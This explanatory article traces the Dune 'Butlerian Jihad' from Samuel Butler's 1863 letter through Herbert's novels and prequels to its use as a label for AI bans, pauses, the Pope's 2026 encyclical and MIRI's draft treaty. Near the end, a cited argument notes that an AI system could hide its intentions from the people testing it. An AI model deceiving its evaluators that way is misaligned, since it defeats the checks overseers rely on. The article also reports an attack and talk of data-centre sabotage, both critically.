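# "Butlerian Jihad" as a label for opposition to AI

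## What is the Butlerian Jihad in Dune, and what was it a revolt against?

In the *Dune* novels of the American science fiction writer Frank Herbert (1920–1986), the Butlerian Jihad is an uprising in which humanity destroyed its computers, about ten thousand years before the first novel begins. A religious ban on building new ones still holds in the novels. People online now use the phrase for opposition to artificial intelligence, whether calls to ban it, campaigns to pause its development or the wider backlash against it.

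### Samuel Butler's war on machines

The idea of such a war is a century older than *Dune*. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He applied to machinery the theory that Charles Darwin had published in *On the Origin of Species* less than four years before. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints the full letter, which traces machines from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. Butler thought that machines had developed far faster than any plant or animal, and that usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays for living things. He took useless leftover parts in some machines as signs of descent from earlier ones, and he expected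 watches to drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that people were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would serve them as intellect had served humanity. He concluded that humans would in time be "the inferior race".

Butler expected the machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and on the whole kindly, rather than kill them, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He thought this had already begun, with more men every day "bound down as slaves to tend them". He called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that anyone who called this impossible only proved that people were already in servitude. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he also jokes in the same letter about steam engines mating.

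In 1872 Samuel Butler reworked the idea in *Erewhon*, a satire about an imaginary country whose people destroyed most of their machines long ago. Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", pose as a translation of the treatise that persuaded them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, highlights a further worry in these chapters, that people whose machines take care of everything may grow weak because natural selection no longer weeds out the unfit. Yet in another essay, "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler suggested that humans and machines evolving together might make humans more capable. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Butler, Samuel* treats the ban in *Erewhon* as a harsh parody meant to reduce Darwin's theory to absurdity. Butler denied this aim in the preface to the second edition, but on either reading he was not simply campaigning against machinery.

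It seems likely that Herbert took the name from Samuel Butler, but the link is an inference. An essay in the magazine Plough presents the name as a nod to *Erewhon* without giving evidence, and it credits to the novel a passage that is in the 1863 letter. Pessimists Archive writes only that the letter "is thought to have inspired" the Jihad. The fan-written Dune Wiki's *The Butlerian Jihad* describes the name only as a possible allusion. None of them cites a statement by Herbert. The link rests on Butler's surname, his call to destroy all machines, and his novel about a society that did so.

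A rival, less well-supported story appears in a blog post, *Rage against the machine* (2014). It says Herbert borrowed the name from a friend, the lawyer Frank Butler, who as a student had helped to stop a Seattle freeway. The blogger admitted finding almost no source for Butler's part in that campaign. The dates also count against the story. *Dune* came out in 1965 with the phrase already in its glossary. In Crosscut's *Concrete dragons* (2013), Butler recalled Herbert trying to sell the novel to every student he met at a training weekend for activists in the spring of 1970.

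### What the novels say

Herbert's six *Dune* novels, written between 1965 and 1985, never tell the story of the Jihad. They mention it only in passing, mostly through characters who live ten thousand years or more after it. The essayist Gwern Branwen has collected the main passages in *Dune notes*.

Herbert gives the fullest definition in the glossary to the first novel. He calls the Jihad "the crusade against computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and dates it from 201 to 108 B.G., before the founding of the Spacing Guild, which later controls all travel between the stars. The novels use "thinking machine" loosely for any computer or robot that does the work of a human mind. The war left behind a religious commandment, found in the Orange Catholic Bible, the scripture of Herbert's future empire: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

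Early in the first novel, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, a secretive order of women with extraordinary mental and bodily training, explains the reason for the war to the young hero, Paul Atreides. People once handed their thinking over to machines, she tells him, hoping that this would make them free, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." In her account, the masters were people who used machines to control others. The line has been going around social media again, according to Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*.

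Elsewhere in the same book, Herbert describes the Jihad in religious terms. It brought "two generations of chaos" (which only roughly matches the glossary's 93 years), the masses overthrew "the god of machine-logic", and a new principle took its place: "Man may not be replaced." The complaint here is about human dignity, and there is no particular oppressor.

Later novels put more emphasis on the Jihad as a revolt against a way of thinking as well as against machines. Leto II, Paul's son and a tyrant who rules for some 3,500 years, carries the memories of his ancestors, and in one scene he relives the Jihad. A preacher tells a congregation that humans must set their own guidelines because machines cannot do it for them, and that the Jihad gets rid of "the things which destroy us as humans". In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto explains that the target was "a machine-attitude as much as the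 machines". He says people destroyed the machines because they had set them up to take over their sense of beauty and the selfhood from which they make living judgments.

Near the end of the series, Odrade, a Bene Gesserit leader, realises that she has touched on the force that powered the Jihad, which she calls "mob motivation". This fits Herbert's account of his purpose. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* quotes him recalling that *Dune* began with the idea of a long novel about the "messianic convulsions" that overtake human societies. The books also use "jihad" critically for the war Paul starts, in which his followers kill in his name across the known worlds and he cannot call them off.

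### The world after the war

The Reverend Mother approves of the results, telling Paul that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop. Schools opened to train people to do what machines had done. Two great ones survive in her day: her own order, which focuses on politics, and the Guild, which she believes teaches something close to pure mathematics. Guild navigators steer ships using the spice, a drug that gives them a limited view of the future. Noble houses and rulers also employ Mentats, people trained from youth to store facts and calculate as computers once did. Herbert calls them human computers, and some of the old distrust of machines extends to them.

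The rest of the society is feudal, and an emperor shares power with hereditary great houses and the Guild. Religious feeling does much to keep the ban in force, but the ban is never complete. In *Dune Messiah* (1969) Herbert writes that the Jihad had wiped thinking machines from "most of the universe", and engineers on the planet Ix go on making devices that test the limits of the commandment or break it. The machine-attitude also survives. Herbert describes one man who repeats the Butlerian creed but lives by routine and records, surrounded by Mentats and enormous filing systems, and who "preferred machines to men, statistics to individuals".

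Dune Wiki gives another, simpler reason for the ban, calling the Jihad a useful plot device because a far future without computers left Herbert free to write about people, religion and power. Popular Science takes the same view and doubts that he meant the episode as a warning. This may explain why he never settled on one cause, since he needed the machines gone but could let each character give a different account of why.

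### The prequels and Omnius

Many people know a different version of the Jihad, from the *Dune* books that Herbert's son Brian Herbert and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson wrote after Herbert's death. A trilogy that opens with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002) shows the war directly. In these prequels, twenty ambitious humans called the Titans use thinking machines to seize a complacent empire. They give an artificial intelligence called Omnius too much freedom to act, and it overthrows them and rules most of humanity for centuries. The revolt starts when Erasmus, a robot that studies people by torturing and dissecting them, kills the infant son of a captive, Serena Butler. In the war of survival that follows, humans destroy Earth with nuclear weapons to get rid of the copy of Omnius there. By the end they have bombed every planet the machines control, killing millions of human slaves as well.

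A trace of the older version remains, since the Titans are men with machines who enslave other men, but for most of the story the master is a computer, Omnius. *The Butlerian Jihad*, a page on the official Dune Novels site, describes the trilogy as the work of writers using "Frank Herbert's own notes", but there is little evidence that Omnius came from them. In an interview quoted in *Dune notes*, Brian Herbert said he found his father's notes for a seventh *Dune* novel in a safe-deposit box, and Anderson said boxes of notes were used for an earlier set of prequels. In the quoted passages, neither says that Omnius came from those notes.

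### Was it a war against extermination?

Gwern argues that the prequels get the original Jihad wrong, and that Frank Herbert never intended a robot uprising to wipe out humanity. Much of the argument is about wording. The commandment forbids imitating a mind, whereas survivors of an attempted genocide would more naturally forbid machines that can kill or act on their own. A preacher rallying people against exterminators would not complain that the enemy sets their guidelines. Another passage in the novels describes an artificial intelligence as having once "guided" humanity, which is an odd word for enslavement. Gwern also argues that people fighting for their lives do not need a mob to motivate them.

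The most elaborate step in Gwern's argument concerns Alia, Paul's sister and the regent in *Children of Dune* (1976). She too carries ancestral memories, which Gwern takes to include the time of the Jihad. Annoyed with her Mentat, she wishes for a "compliant machine" to do his job and thinks, "You could never distrust a machine." A machine that could give political advice as well as a Mentat would be a powerful AI. If such a machine had enslaved humanity and almost destroyed it, Alia would remember and could not think machines so trustworthy. So, on this argument, no Omnius existed in Frank Herbert's version.

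This argument fails as a proof. Alia is an unreliable source because, by this point in the novel, a dead ancestor's personality is taking over her mind. Her memories may not cover the whole war, and someone can wish for an obedient machine while knowing that others were not obedient. The point about mobs is also weak, since crowd passion can drive a war for survival too. There is some evidence for the opposite view. The glossary lists "conscious robots" among the enemies, which suggests machines with some will of their own, and one passage mentions the Jihad's "destruction and slaughter", though it doesn't specify who slaughtered whom.

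Herbert imagined machines hunting humans to extinction, but he did not use that plot for the Jihad. It appears in *God Emperor of Dune*, where a young woman named Siona has a vision of "seeking machines" closing in on the last humans in their burrows. Leto's long plan is meant to prevent that future, which Gwern connects with Ixian experiments on self-guided weapons.

Gwern has a strong case that the Jihad was not a revolt against extermination. None of the passages gives that as the cause, and several give another. It is harder to say what the Jihad was. The Reverend Mother blames people who used machines to rule, Leto blames a habit of mind, and Odrade sees a mob. All three are speaking thousands of years later, and the Reverend Mother belongs to an order that owes its importance to the ban. Popular Science's summary, in which the machines had produced a ruling class of technocrats, is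 a fair reading of her line, but it is more definite than anything Herbert wrote.

A third version appeared in Herbert's lifetime, in *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), a companion volume edited by the English professor Willis McNelly. In it, a woman named Jehanne Butler founds the revolt after a self-programming computer in charge of a hospital aborts her child without good cause. The discovery that it has done the same to others sets off the crusade. The scale is much smaller than in the prequels, which renamed her Serena. This version is also closer to the novels, because the offence is a machine making a judgment that belongs to people. McNelly later recalled, in a statement reproduced in *Dune notes*, that he and Herbert had planned a novel about the Jihad along broadly these lines, and that Herbert had approved the outline and a first chapter before he died. If so, this version has the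 best claim to Herbert's approval, though McNelly also said he had nothing in writing from Herbert about it.

### Herbert on real computers

Although he invented the Jihad, Herbert was enthusiastic about computers and did not expect them to overpower people. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, a beginner's guide to the home computer, Herbert and Barnard (1980) call the fear that "computer intelligence" will one day defeat human intelligence a "scare story" and add, "That makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen." Their main argument is that a switch in a computer has two connections, while its counterpart in the brain can have as many as 300,000. This argument is weak, because the number of connections per switch sets no obvious limit on what a large enough machine can do. They also doubt that mechanical rules can capture what a brain does, and they insist that a computer has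 no wants or plans and that its so-called errors all lead back to some human being.

Herbert worried about the people who owned computers. He and Barnard write that these owners are already taking advantage of everyone else. They say that businesses and government store and sell private information, and that billing departments time invoices to overcharge customers by small amounts that add up. They suspect a conspiracy, partly unconscious, to keep the machines in the hands of "an elite few". The Reverend Mother makes much the same complaint in Dune, published fifteen years earlier, but Herbert and Barnard are writing about real companies.

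Their remedy is the opposite of the one in the novels. They argue that laws cannot keep pace with machines that work so fast, and that "[a]ny attempt to ban them will only drive computers underground." They advise anyone who fears people with computers to buy a computer and learn to program it.

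## Who uses the phrase about AI, and what do they mean by it?

For a long time, it was mainly *Dune* readers who discussed the Butlerian Jihad, and they did so among themselves. A few writers applied the phrase to real technology early on, including the novelist Ricardo Pinto on a blog in 2015 and the American columnist Jonah Goldberg in a newspaper in 2018. But the older posts collected in *Butlerian Jihad*, an entry in Know Your Meme's online encyclopedia of internet jokes, are mostly about fiction. In 2016 and 2019, Reddit users compared the Jihad with a similar robot war in the game Warhammer 40,000. In April 2020, a user of the forum r/dune got over 1,000 upvotes for a meme that mocked the prequels as having turned Herbert's idea into a book about "Nazi robots".

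By 2022 people were using the phrase to joke about the news. That March, Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer who campaigned against voting machines, announced a class action lawsuit against "all machines". A Twitter user called this the beginning of the Butlerian Jihad and got about 5,000 likes. On 13 October, some weeks before the release of ChatGPT, another user praised r/dune for banning AI-generated art and added "Butlerian Jihad indeed". That post got about 63,500 likes.

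Know Your Meme has not confirmed the entry, and the entry's figures are for single posts. They show that the phrase could reach a large audience by 2022, but not how common it was. People have used the phrase to call for a revolt against AI, to argue against one, to predict one and to make jokes, but the examples below can't show how common the phrase is or which use is most common.

### Calls for a Jihad

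In 2021, the American neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a moral case for a Butlerian Jihad against "strong AI", meaning machines comparable to a human mind. He thought the best systems of the time, such as the language model GPT-3, had not reached that level but might be getting close.

Hoel wanted a reason to oppose strong AI that would hold whether its effects turned out good or bad, because he thought one could argue just as well for a utopia of great hospitals, automated farms and endless leisure as for a dystopia in which robots hunt people to death. He argued that building strong AI would produce failed minds, or "monsters", along the way. More important to him, strong AI is "immoral in and of itself", because people would have little use for it except as a race of robotic slaves. He also called it an abomination, since it would not be an evolved being. On this view, society should refuse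 to build it on principle, much as people in *Dune* obey the commandment.

One reader who commented on Hoel's essay asked why it would be wrong to keep machines as slaves, since they are not human. Another pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, intelligence doesn't require consciousness. The slavery argument depends on this point, because if a machine can do all human work without feeling anything, nobody wrongs it by putting it to work. Hoel is then left with the claim that it is an abomination, which will persuade few people who don't already feel that way. Hoel acknowledged that there is no scientific theory of consciousness. That is a reason to be careful about building machines that might be conscious, but it is an argument about risk, and he had wanted to avoid arguing from uncertain outcomes.

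Other readers doubted that a ban would work. One noted that people in *Dune* adopted their rule only after a long war had made the danger real, and expected the same to happen here. This reader also thought a ban would be impossible to enforce if work on language models and self-driving cars continued, because that work would supply the parts for strong AI. Another proposed pausing AI for a few centuries, because any benefits would still be available afterwards.

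In a 2023 essay, the American magazine Compact called for a ban on AI, mainly on economic grounds. The essay appeared no earlier than April, since it mentions Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT that month. Compact argued that the left and the right were both turning away from free-market globalisation and towards protecting workers, but that AI could wipe out any gains by eliminating the jobs being protected from foreign competition.

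Compact wanted to go further than the six-month moratorium proposed in an open letter in March 2023. Under its plan, national codes would specify which kinds of automation each industry could use, and politicians would find the codes hard to loosen. One stated aim would be to prevent artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people in all areas. The plan's basic rule was that the more general, generative, open-ended and human-like a system is, the less the law should permit it, which Compact described as "very much in the spirit of the Butlerian Jihad". The plan made large exceptions for existing tools for jobs like data analysis, specialised systems in laboratories and factories, and enough military AI to keep up with rivals such as China.

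Compact used the word "jihad" for the strength of feeling it expected AI to arouse, and said the change could be a "peaceful, pre-emptive reformation" instead of a violent uprising. It hoped that office and manual workers would unite against the companies that stood to profit. It also hoped for a cultural revival, citing the Mentats and the Guild as examples of what people might become once they stopped relying on machines.

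Compact proposes a "permanent prohibition" on advanced AI in many industries, but later says putting AI in a "deep freeze" would allow time for a peaceful transition to some kind of post-human future. The plan's military exception leaves powerful AI with the governments that have the strongest reasons to build it. Compact expects the United States and China to limit it between themselves, as the great powers did with nuclear weapons, but gives little reason to think checking a rival's software would be as easy as counting its missiles.

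Parker Settecase, who writes a newsletter on philosophy, makes a much milder proposal in his essay *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad? (Kind Of)* (2024). He calls AI "strong" if it is conscious and "general" if it is capable across all the areas where people are. The machines feared in science fiction are usually both. He thinks the trouble today comes from systems that are neither, above all generative AI, which produces text and images. He suggests that it may be time to shun generative AI, and people can do that without a law or a war.

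Settecase's reading of *Dune* fits opposition to chatbots. He stresses a line in which the Reverend Mother rewords the commandment so that it forbids machines that "counterfeit" a human mind, and a program that imitates human writing is closer to that description than a robot army is. He is less convincing when he classes chatbots as narrow AI, like chess engines, since one chatbot can translate a letter, write a program and explain a legal document.

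Some writers raise the possibility of a Jihad against AI without calling for one. The Blaze's *What 'Dune' teaches us about human achievement and the dangers of AI*, an undated article on an American conservative site, asks whether people will need their own Jihad once machines make life-and-death decisions. It says the original war began when a machine decreed an abortion. That story suits an argument about machines deciding who lives, but it comes from *The Dune Encyclopedia*, not Herbert's novels.

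### A religious case against it

The Blaze also published the fullest argument against a Butlerian Jihad, *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, by its editor at large, James Poulos. He writes that people have been asking him when the real one would start since his book *Human Forever* came out in 2021. Some assumed he was in favour, and a few spoke of a "Poulosian Jihad". The article is undated but almost certainly no earlier than 2023, because Poulos complains about the influence of proposals for airstrikes on data centres, which became widely known that year.

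Poulos objects to holy war as such. He argues that for about 500 years the West has repeatedly gone to war believing the stakes justified any means. Millions died, and each round of war left behind more powerful weapons. He thinks this record is one reason many people came to see superhuman technology as the last hope of escaping the cycle. Others now see holy war as the last hope of escaping that technology, and he expects the same result. He traces both hopes to a loss of faith that Christ and the church are enough to meet the threat.

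Still, Poulos does not side with the AI companies. He quotes Meta's chief AI scientist, who had argued that the printing press caused religious conflicts but that society progressed because of it. Poulos calls this a "terrible argument" for letting AI develop freely. He would rather people freely chose to press the "off" button, out of love for the humanity God gave them.

Much of this will persuade only Christians, and it includes a sweeping, hostile account of Islam that many Muslims would reject. Poulos also gets some of the fiction wrong. He says *Dune* takes place in a universe where Christ never existed, but the novels are set in humanity's own far future, and their scripture is partly descended from Christianity. The detail he considers probably the most important, that humans had to destroy Earth with nuclear weapons to win, comes from the prequels. The best part of the article is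 his warning about wars in which the end justifies any means, which doesn't depend on these points or on his theology. The alternative is weaker, because people can switch off their own devices but not a system that someone else owns and wants to keep running.

### Predictions of a revolt

Some people use the phrase as a forecast, whether or not they want it to come true. The reasoning usually starts with jobs. Software can replace people who work at a screen long before robots can replace plumbers or nurses, so office workers would lose their jobs first, and too quickly to retrain. Most of what would improve ordinary life, such as new drugs or a machine that cooks dinner, depends on slower progress in the physical world. For some years, then, many people would see the harm AI had done them and little of its potential benefit. On this view, a few years of unemployment at 15 or 20 percent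 would set off mass protests, sabotage of data centres and violence against people in the industry. Business owners might join in too, because customers without salaries would stop buying.

People who make this argument don't necessarily oppose AI. It can equally be a reason to introduce AI slowly, so that the benefits arrive before people get angry. However, the unemployment figures are guesses, and people who lose their jobs don't always blame the technology. They may blame their employer, the government or foreigners. The argument also assumes that robots will lag well behind software. If they don't, more people would lose their jobs, but the benefits would also arrive sooner.

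In *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, Charles McBryde (2026) says he had predicted that the phrase would enter public life as "a kind of political vocabulary" and lead to paranoia and violence. He felt vindicated when he read that a man arrested over an April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online.

### Jokes

Most of the examples in Know Your Meme are less serious. The entry calls the phrase a "tongue-in-cheek" way to talk about slowing or stopping AI, a cause it associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, someone made a fake news broadcast announcing that the country had launched the Butlerian Jihad. Another meme reads "Butlerian jihad or something I don't know I haven't read Dune". A commenter wrote "Butlerian Jihad intensifies" under a story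 about a chess-playing robot that broke a seven-year-old's finger.

The humour comes from comparing a small piece of news to a galactic war, and it is often hard to tell how serious the person is. The user who praised r/dune was joking about a holy war but seems to have sincerely supported the ban on AI art. This mixture of joke and approval became much more visible in May 2026, when the news was about the Pope.

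### Did the Pope declare the Butlerian Jihad?

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Within days, users on Instagram and X announced that the Pope had declared the Butlerian Jihad. Nasha Niva's *Why Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical is Compared to the Butlerian Jihad* (2026), an article from a Belarusian news outlet, describes memes that used film stills of Paul Atreides, although the character was born thousands of years after the Jihad. Atheists joked that they would return to the church if it really started burning data centres.

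The Pope's language contributed to this use of the phrase. The encyclical opens with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together. At the launch, Leo said that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed". According to missionsocieties.ca's *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*, he acknowledged that the wording was forceful and said the moment needed words capable of "awakening consciences".

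In the Associated Press story *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel*, Krysta Fauria (2026) also attributes the enthusiasm for the Pope's remarks partly to a feeling, especially among young people, that few leaders take the effects of AI seriously. In *The Pope has declared holy war on AI*, a column published under the heading "The New Butlerian Jihad", the culture writer Emma Garland is plainly joking about the war, but she seriously objects that companies have pushed AI into email, healthcare and children's books without most people wanting it. She writes that this is why the Pope came across as a voice of reason.

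Leo writes in the encyclical that disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity". ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026), a guide by the newsletter's Catholic chip analyst, quotes the passage at length. Leo wants to free AI from monopoly control and from the race for military and commercial dominance, and to open it to public debate. Nasha Niva reports that he also wants to keep algorithms from making military decisions, and that he calls the harvesting of medical and genetic data from vulnerable regions a form of digital colonialism.

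Much of the letter is about work. It builds on *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical in which Leo XIII defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. Leo XIV calls work "a requirement of the human condition" and says that financial help for the poor, though sometimes necessary, can't be the only answer. ChinaTalk interprets this as rejecting a future in which machines do everything and people live on a basic income. It finds familiar remedies in the text, such as stronger unions, taxes and social protection to limit the concentration of wealth, and decisions made as close as possible to the people they affect. Leo XIV also rejects using technology to make people more than human.

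None of this amounts to an AI prohibition. Leo says that technology is not "inherently evil", and Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch. A call for holy war would be especially out of place in this encyclical because, as Fauria reports, it describes the church's long-standing theory of just war as "outdated" and recommends dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness. Fauria's description of the letter as a call for "robust regulation" is much closer, although Leo also writes that "merely regulating" AI is not enough, and his subject is wider than AI. In a survey of reactions, The Catholic Herald (2026) quotes the technology site TechCrunch's view that "AI is the hook" for older and more widespread problems.

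ChinaTalk uses the phrase as a mild insult for people at one extreme of the debate. It concludes that Pope Leo's encyclical is "neither weak tea nor jihad", and says that "half-baked takes" came from everyone from the commentator Dean Ball to "Butlerian jihadists". Ball thought Leo had avoided the hard questions about machine intelligence.

The memes did have a point, because Herbert and the Pope share a complaint, although their remedies are quite different. Leo writes, in a line that Garland quotes, that technology gets its character from the people who design, fund, regulate and use it, and he worries about what happens when a few companies control it. This is close to the Reverend Mother's complaint about men with machines enslaving other men. Nasha Niva sees another parallel in his warning against handing moral choices over to machines, but adds that the Vatican is not going to destroy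 computers. Nasha Niva also guesses, without evidence, that Leo, who comes from Chicago and studied mathematics, read *Dune* when he was young, but the fantasy writer he quotes in the encyclical is Tolkien.

### Technology or domination?

McBryde published his essay three days after the encyclical. He jokes that he dropped his planned title, "Who Will Declare The Butlerian Jihad?", because the Pope had just declared it. He writes from the left and mainly criticises other people on the left, who he thinks have turned a story about domination into one about technology. In his view the Jihad was "a war on technocracy, not technology", and its targets were the people who used machines to rule. He says that people who quote the commandment as a slogan against AI read it as a fundamentalist reads the Bible, ignoring its context. He worries that activists who do this may come to think that throwing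 a brick through a data centre window is all the political action they need.

McBryde also takes Herbert's last reference to the Jihad in the novels, the passage about "mob motivation", as a warning against moral panic. He further argues that the war did not make people free, since it led to a stagnant society that mainly benefits a few groups like the Reverend Mother's own order.

McBryde's argument usefully corrects anyone who treats the Jihad as a triumph. It also matters in practice for the left, because banning a machine does little for workers if the same people stay in charge. But McBryde goes too far in saying that the target was "never the tools". He treats the Reverend Mother's account of the war as probably the best guide to Herbert's own view, then warns that she has an interest in how people see the war. In other passages, Leto counts the machines themselves among the targets,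 and the commandment forbids building a certain kind of machine no matter who would own it.

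## Does the label fit the movements and proposals it is applied to?

Hoel and Compact both wanted a lasting ban on advanced AI, so they had some reason to borrow Herbert's phrase. People also apply it to campaigns that ask for less. An AI pause halts some AI development until stated conditions hold, whereas an AI prohibition bans some or all AI with no planned end. The people of *Dune* live under a prohibition. Many of today's campaigners want a pause, though they don't always call it that. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental work. By these definitions they were asking for a pause, because the ban would last only until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could go ahead safely, along with strong public support.

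### A draft agreement against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in detail how governments could carry out such a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and admit that the political will to adopt their draft doesn't exist yet.

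Under Article I, each country promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so, and to stop activities that bring it materially closer. Each country also promises to help, or at least not to obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the agreement. The definition of superintelligence is based on capability and covers any AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

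Nobody can reliably predict how capable a new system will be, so the draft limits the computation used to train it. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that, so the limit is slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller ones would need no permission. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A secret cluster of sixteen H100s would take about a week to do 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

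The agreement would leave a lot of AI in use. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were already over the limit in mid-2025, although developers could not train them much further. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. Scher and colleagues also chose not to propose scrapping the world's AI chips. They acknowledge that scrapping them would be safer in one respect, because a country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild.

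Herbert's commandment would allow very little of this. On most readings, a chatbot that gives advice and writes essays is a machine in the likeness of a human mind, but the draft would leave existing chatbots running. A machine unlike a human mind that could wipe out humanity would violate Article I but might not violate the commandment.

The draft is stricter than the commandment in one respect, since it bans research that would make general AI more capable, while the commandment only forbids making a machine. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a fixed limit on computation would soon be too high, and ordinary home computers might eventually be dangerous. Governments would therefore keep track of researchers in neighbouring fields, interview them and protect whistleblowers.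 Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative.

Under Article XII, countries would normally enforce the treaty first through sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, and there was credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, a country could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. This applies to countries that never signed as well as to members. The attacking country could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and it would have to state publicly what would make it stop.

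The agreement has "unlimited duration", which sounds like the ban in *Dune*, but Scher and colleagues mean it to end when AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They think this could take decades, and they suggest several possible conditions for ending it, such as a field of alignment research (work on making AI reliably do what people intend) with years of success behind it. These conditions appear in their explanation of the agreement but not in its articles. Amendments need the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could turn the intended pause into a lasting prohibition by refusing to end it after everyone else thought it safe to stop.

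### Proposals that rely on ordinary law

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes something closer to ordinary regulation. Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month moratorium. He wants to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. Systems with only one or two of these properties, which he calls "Tool AI", could continue. He would cap the computation used to train and run AI, partly through security features in the chips, and make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems with all three properties. Rules would get tougher as the risk increased, and international agreements would come later.

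Aguirre allows that people may eventually build systems that are more like "wise and powerful benefactors" than tools, but only once they know how to do it safely and humanity as a whole has deliberately decided to. He gives no test for when that point has come, so his pause could also last a very long time.

Joep Meindertsma founded the protest movement PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, the movement aims to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute. Holly Elmore, who runs a separate organisation, PauseAI US, was on her way to a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack described below happened. Elmore says she expelled the founders of a more radical group, Stop AI, because they wanted to engage in illegal civil disobedience.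 Stop AI has protested at the offices of AI companies and says it has always been nonviolent.

| | The Jihad | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Computers, thinking machines and conscious robots | Superintelligence, large training runs and research leading towards it | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once | "Dangerous frontier AI" |
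| Duration | Permanent | Until it is safe, possibly decades | Until humanity decides it can safely go further | A pause, as the name suggests |
| Means | Mass uprising, then religious law | Treaty, inspections and sanctions, with military force as a last resort | Limits on computation, liability and regulation, then treaties | Lawful protest and lobbying |
| Reason | Characters disagree; domination and loss of human judgement are both suggested | Mainly the risk of human extinction | Loss of control, concentrated power and the replacement of people | Danger to human survival |

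The label fits the means worst, since nobody in the last three columns wants a mob to smash computers. It fits Aguirre's reasons best. He warns that a handful of companies could take over much of economic life, which recalls the Reverend Mother's complaint about men with machines. He also urges humanity to "decide not to build our replacement", and one of the principles that came out of the Jihad was "Man may not be replaced." The draft agreement is further from Herbert's novels because it aims mainly to prevent extinction, and the novels don't give the threat of extinction as the cause of the war.

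The label fits the wider public even less well. Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities want AI development to be slower and more careful, and don't want smarter-than-human AI that would replace them. But he thinks they do want useful AI tools and the growth and scientific breakthroughs these could bring. Someone may also want slower development only to give schools more time to adapt, without supporting prohibition.

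### Could a pause turn into a Jihad?

On LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, one commenter called the phrase a "horrible metaphor" and asked people to stop using it. The commenter argued that the taboo in *Dune* came out of a huge and bloody war and was meant to be permanent, so it was nothing like a pause. Someone replied that they wouldn't mind if society stayed indefinitely at its 2016 level of AI and computing, so for some people the permanence is part of the appeal.

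Even people who want a short pause might get a long one. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), put the chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty banning tests above ground. Moratoriums on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes have also lasted, and it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them.

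Barnett also gives reasons to expect this with AI. If ending a pause requires proof that a system is safe, nobody may be able to provide it, because a system could hide its intentions from the people testing it. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in ability, and governments might be afraid to lift it. People might also fight to keep the pause for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs.

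His historical cases don't show how likely this is, because he chose them all himself. He also lists some that went the opposite way. For example, scientists soon lifted the 1974 moratorium on experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The nuclear tests are a weaker example than they seem, since the Soviet Union and the United States both resumed testing in 1961, before they agreed on the treaty, and the treaty let them continue underground. Still, the argument about proof is strong, and it applies directly to the draft agreement. The agreement's suggested conditions include a consensus that alignment methods work, and experts could disagree about that for decades.

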